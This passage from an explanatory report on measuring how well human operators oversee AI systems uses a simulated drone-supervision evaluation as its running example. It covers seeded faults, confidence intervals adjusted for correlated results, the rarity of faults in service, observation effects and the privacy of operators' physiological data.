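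Sensors are worth adding only to answer a specific question. For example, an eye tracker could show whether operators who missed a frozen battery reading had looked at it. An EEG cap with no such purpose would add cost and discomfort. Current models that combine physiological signals cannot reliably identify individual lapses.

### Recording how control passes between person and machine

A log is most useful if it preserves the order of events. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) propose recording how people hand work to an AI system and take it back. They would track the scope of what a person hands over, the checking that the person does afterwards, and the recovery of control after a problem. For a drone operator, one record might look like this:

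- Scope: the operator lets the software fly all ten drones and classify every image.
- Checking: she opens 12 of the 100 images and compares two battery readings with the flight log.
- Recovery: she notices a wrong classification after 40 seconds and sends the drone back 15 seconds later.

The three parts need to be read together, because an operator who hands over a lot of work and recovers quickly from a fault may be overseeing the system better than one who hands over a little and never checks it. Chiatti and colleagues would also record time pressure, the stakes and how competent the operator thinks the AI is, since an operator who skips a check may be rushed rather than complacent.

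One experiment shows why trust ratings alone would miss much about how people oversee an AI. Fifty-six people, mostly computer science students, each judged an AI's answers to seven questions about videos. They rated their trust in the AI and said whether they would reject its help with a similar task, use it but check the output, or hand over the task completely. They rated their trust at 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 4 in 217 cases, but chose to hand over the task completely in only 45 of them. They also became more willing to delegate during the session, without a matching rise in trust.

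These were stated intentions with no consequences, and many people who say they would check an answer might not. The proposed record would capture actual checking, but Chiatti and colleagues have not yet built or validated it. It would also miss some checks, because software can log when an operator opens an image but not when she looks at a battery reading that is always on the screen.

### A worked example

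In an invented example, thirty trained operators supervise ten simulated drones. The claim being tested is the one above, with a pass mark of 80%. Each operator does six runs of about half an hour, four with one seeded fault each and two with none. The operators correct 78 of the 120 faults in time, or 65%.

The 120 results are not fully independent, because an operator who catches one fault is more likely to catch another. If the correlation between results from the same person is 0.2, then

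effective sample = 120 / (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2) = 75

The test is therefore about as informative as 75 faults that each went to a different person. The 95% interval is

0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 75) = 0.65 ± 0.11

or about 54% to 76%. Ignoring the correlation would have given a slightly narrower interval of 56% to 74%. Even the upper end is below 80%, so the claim fails. To put the whole interval above 80%, operators would have had to correct about 105 faults. They also intervened unnecessarily in 3 of the 60 fault-free runs (5%). That meets the 10% limit, but the interval extends to about 14%, so it doesn't establish that the true rate is below the limit.

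The overall rate averages over large differences between the faults. The next table combines the results with the probe answers and with the estimates and trust ratings that operators gave before each run.

| Fault | Corrected | What operators who missed it typically knew and expected | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone loses its GPS signal and drifts | 28 of 30 | Only two misses, too few for a pattern | Review both cases |
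| Two drones are on crossing paths | 24 of 30 | Knew where both drones were heading but did not predict the conflict. Trust was no higher than among other operators | Training in prediction |
| A battery reading freezes at 80% | 10 of 30 | Believed the charge was still 80%. Trust was no higher than among other operators | A display that marks outdated readings |
| The image software misses a vehicle in rain | 16 of 30 | Knew it was raining, but expected 93% accuracy when the real figure was 70% | Information about the software's limits |

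For the battery fault, the only clue was a small timestamp that had stopped changing. Making the frozen reading impossible to mistake for a current one would probably help more than telling operators to be more careful. For the rain fault, the display showed the weather and the operators had noticed it, so a better weather display would help little. Those who caught the fault had expected an accuracy of 74% on average, much closer to the actual figure. Everyone gave these estimates before the run, so catching or missing the fault can't have influenced them.

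The crossing-paths fault is harder to diagnose. Operators had the facts but didn't work out what would happen next, so training might help. A display that draws each drone's future path might help just as much, and six misses are too few to show which would work better. If the logs had shown that these operators were busy with other drones at the time, giving them fewer drones might have been the better remedy.

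These remedies still need to be tested. Evaluators could give a new group of operators the improved battery display and see whether they correct more than a third of those faults. Retesting the original 30 operators would be less informative because they have already learned that a battery reading can freeze.

### Why a single score would mislead

Averaging the measures into a single score for the quality of oversight would hide the problems that the test was supposed to find. For example, operators using one display might correct 90% of faults, answer 70% of probes correctly and rate their trust at 50 out of 100. With another display, the figures might be 50%, 75% and 85. Both displays average 70, although operators using the second leave five times as many faults uncorrected.

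Averaging the measures is a problem partly because higher trust isn't always better. Including a trust rating rewards a machine for gaining people's trust even if it doesn't deserve it, and reversing the rating would reward distrust. Evaluators could instead use the error in operators' expectations of the machine, but they would still have to decide how many uncorrected faults an operator's good understanding should offset in the average.

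Averaging across faults causes a similar problem. If operators in the worked example had corrected every GPS and crossing-paths fault, the overall rate would have risen from 65% to 72%, even though two thirds of the frozen-battery faults would still have gone uncorrected. A company could therefore improve its score by working on the easy faults. Evaluators should report each serious fault separately and set a minimum for each. This requires more data, because with 30 operators, even 28 corrections give an interval of about 79% to 98%, which doesn't quite confirm a minimum of 80%.

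### Faults are commoner in tests than in service

Operators in the worked example meet four faults in three hours. If such faults occur once every 200 hours in real supervision, evaluators would have to watch for 24,000 hours to collect 120 of them. Evaluators therefore have to make faults more frequent in the test, but people miss rare hazards far more often than common ones, as in the laboratory studies that the NTSB cited.

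Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues also apply to monitoring, helps explain why. An operator collects evidence that something is wrong and intervenes once there is enough of it. Suppose an operator reviews image classifications one at a time, and wrong ones look more suspicious than right ones by two standard deviations on average. If half of the classifications are wrong, the operator makes the fewest mistakes by questioning any that look more suspicious than the midpoint between the two averages, which catches 84% of the errors. If only 1% are wrong, most moderately suspicious classifications are right, so the operator makes the fewest mistakes by demanding much stronger evidence, which catches only about 10% of the errors.

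The operator's eyesight and skill are the same in both cases, but it makes sense to require more evidence before acting when faults are rarer. The drop in the catch rate is smaller if operators regard a missed fault as worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the best strategy at a 1% fault rate catches 58% of faults. Real operators don't calculate like this, and the theory leaves out boredom, but it shows why a catch rate from a test with many faults is likely to be too optimistic.

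Evaluators can estimate the size of the problem by varying how often faults occur. They could give one group four faults in six runs and another group one fault in 24 runs. If the first group corrected 65% of its faults and the second 45%, the evaluators should report both figures and warn that the correction rate in service could be even lower.

Another solution is to seed occasional faults during normal work, where this is safe. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. Seeding keeps operators used to finding faults, and evaluators can tell them about each one they missed, which is often impossible with real faults. The main danger is that an operator will dismiss a real fault as a test. Operators therefore need a rule to treat every fault as real, and evaluators must be able to reveal a seeded fault immediately if it starts to distract from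 a real problem.

### Observation, interruptions and small numbers

People may check a machine more carefully when they know someone is evaluating them. They may also give the answers they think their employer wants, a problem Ficke and colleagues list among the limits of self-reports. Evaluators can compare behavior in the test with logs from ordinary shifts, provided the operators know about the logs. If operators open the battery history 12 times an hour in the test but only 4 times at work, the test probably overstates how well they monitor. Longer tests also help, because unusual effort is hard to keep up for days.

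Operators should know that the evaluation includes seeded faults, even if they don't know when the faults will occur. Knowing this will make them more alert, but hiding it could destroy their trust in the evaluators when they found out. If regular seeding continues after the evaluation, the extra alertness may become part of normal work.

Interruptions are a particular problem for tests that try to reproduce real missions. Green and colleagues suggest asking probe questions in a simulator or in separate exercises of less than a day, perhaps with only some of the participants, so that the rest of the test can run without questions. However, awareness in a short exercise may not match awareness ten hours into a mission.

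Green and colleagues also propose using reports that soldiers already make. Commanders specify essential elements of information, the facts they most need about the enemy and the surroundings. Evaluators could measure what share of these an operator reports, how many reports are correct and how long they take. For drone operators, this might mean scoring routine reports on which vehicles have entered an area. This method doesn't interrupt the mission, but it can miss things an operator knows and doesn't report. They describe it as preliminary, pending testing and validation.

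Many specialized systems have only a handful of qualified operators. Giving each of them more faults helps less than it might seem. Eight operators with 15 faults each also produce 120 results, but with the same correlation of 0.2,

effective sample = 120 / (1 + (15 − 1) × 0.2) ≈ 32

If the eight operators also corrected 65% of faults, the interval would run from about 48% to 82%. The effective sample could never exceed 8 / 0.2 = 40, however many faults each person faced. This limit applies when evaluators want to generalize to other operators. If these eight are the only people who will ever supervise the system, evaluators need to know only their performance, and testing them on more faults is more useful.

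Tests with students or new recruits can help compare two displays, because a reading that novices can't interpret may also confuse experts, but they can't establish how many faults experienced operators will catch. To measure that, evaluators could combine results from experienced operators at several sites that use the same system, or have each operator use both the old and new versions in random order. The second approach compares each operator with themselves, so differences between people don't affect the result, though practice with one version may affect performance on the other.

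### Protecting operators' bodily data

Green and colleagues list costly equipment, the need for technical expertise, and the handling of protected health information among the practical obstacles to physiological measures. A recording made to study awareness might also reveal an irregular heartbeat or a sleep disorder. Managers could use signs of fatigue to decide whom to promote or dismiss, and operators who suspected this might refuse to take part or try to influence their readings.

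Removing names may not prevent this, because bodily signals can help identify a person. In a team of eight, colleagues may recognize someone from age and experience alone.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from bodily data, except for medical or safety reasons. Fatigue does not count as an emotion under the Act, but Langer and colleagues ask how this distinction would apply when fatigue is a symptom of depression. It is also unclear how the ban would apply to software that infers distrust from skin conductance, since trust is an attitude that is partly emotional.

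Evaluators should collect only the data they need to answer their question. For example, if evaluators want to know whether operators looked at a frozen battery reading, they can store a yes or no for each fault and delete the eye-camera video. People outside the operators' chain of command should hold any data that could identify individuals, under a written rule against using it for appraisals or discipline. Operators should be able to refuse the sensors and still take part in the rest of the evaluation. Consent alone is weak protection when an employer asks for it, because people may fear the consequences of refusing. Logs and probe scores need similar rules, since a manager could misuse a list of who missed which fault as easily as a heart recording.
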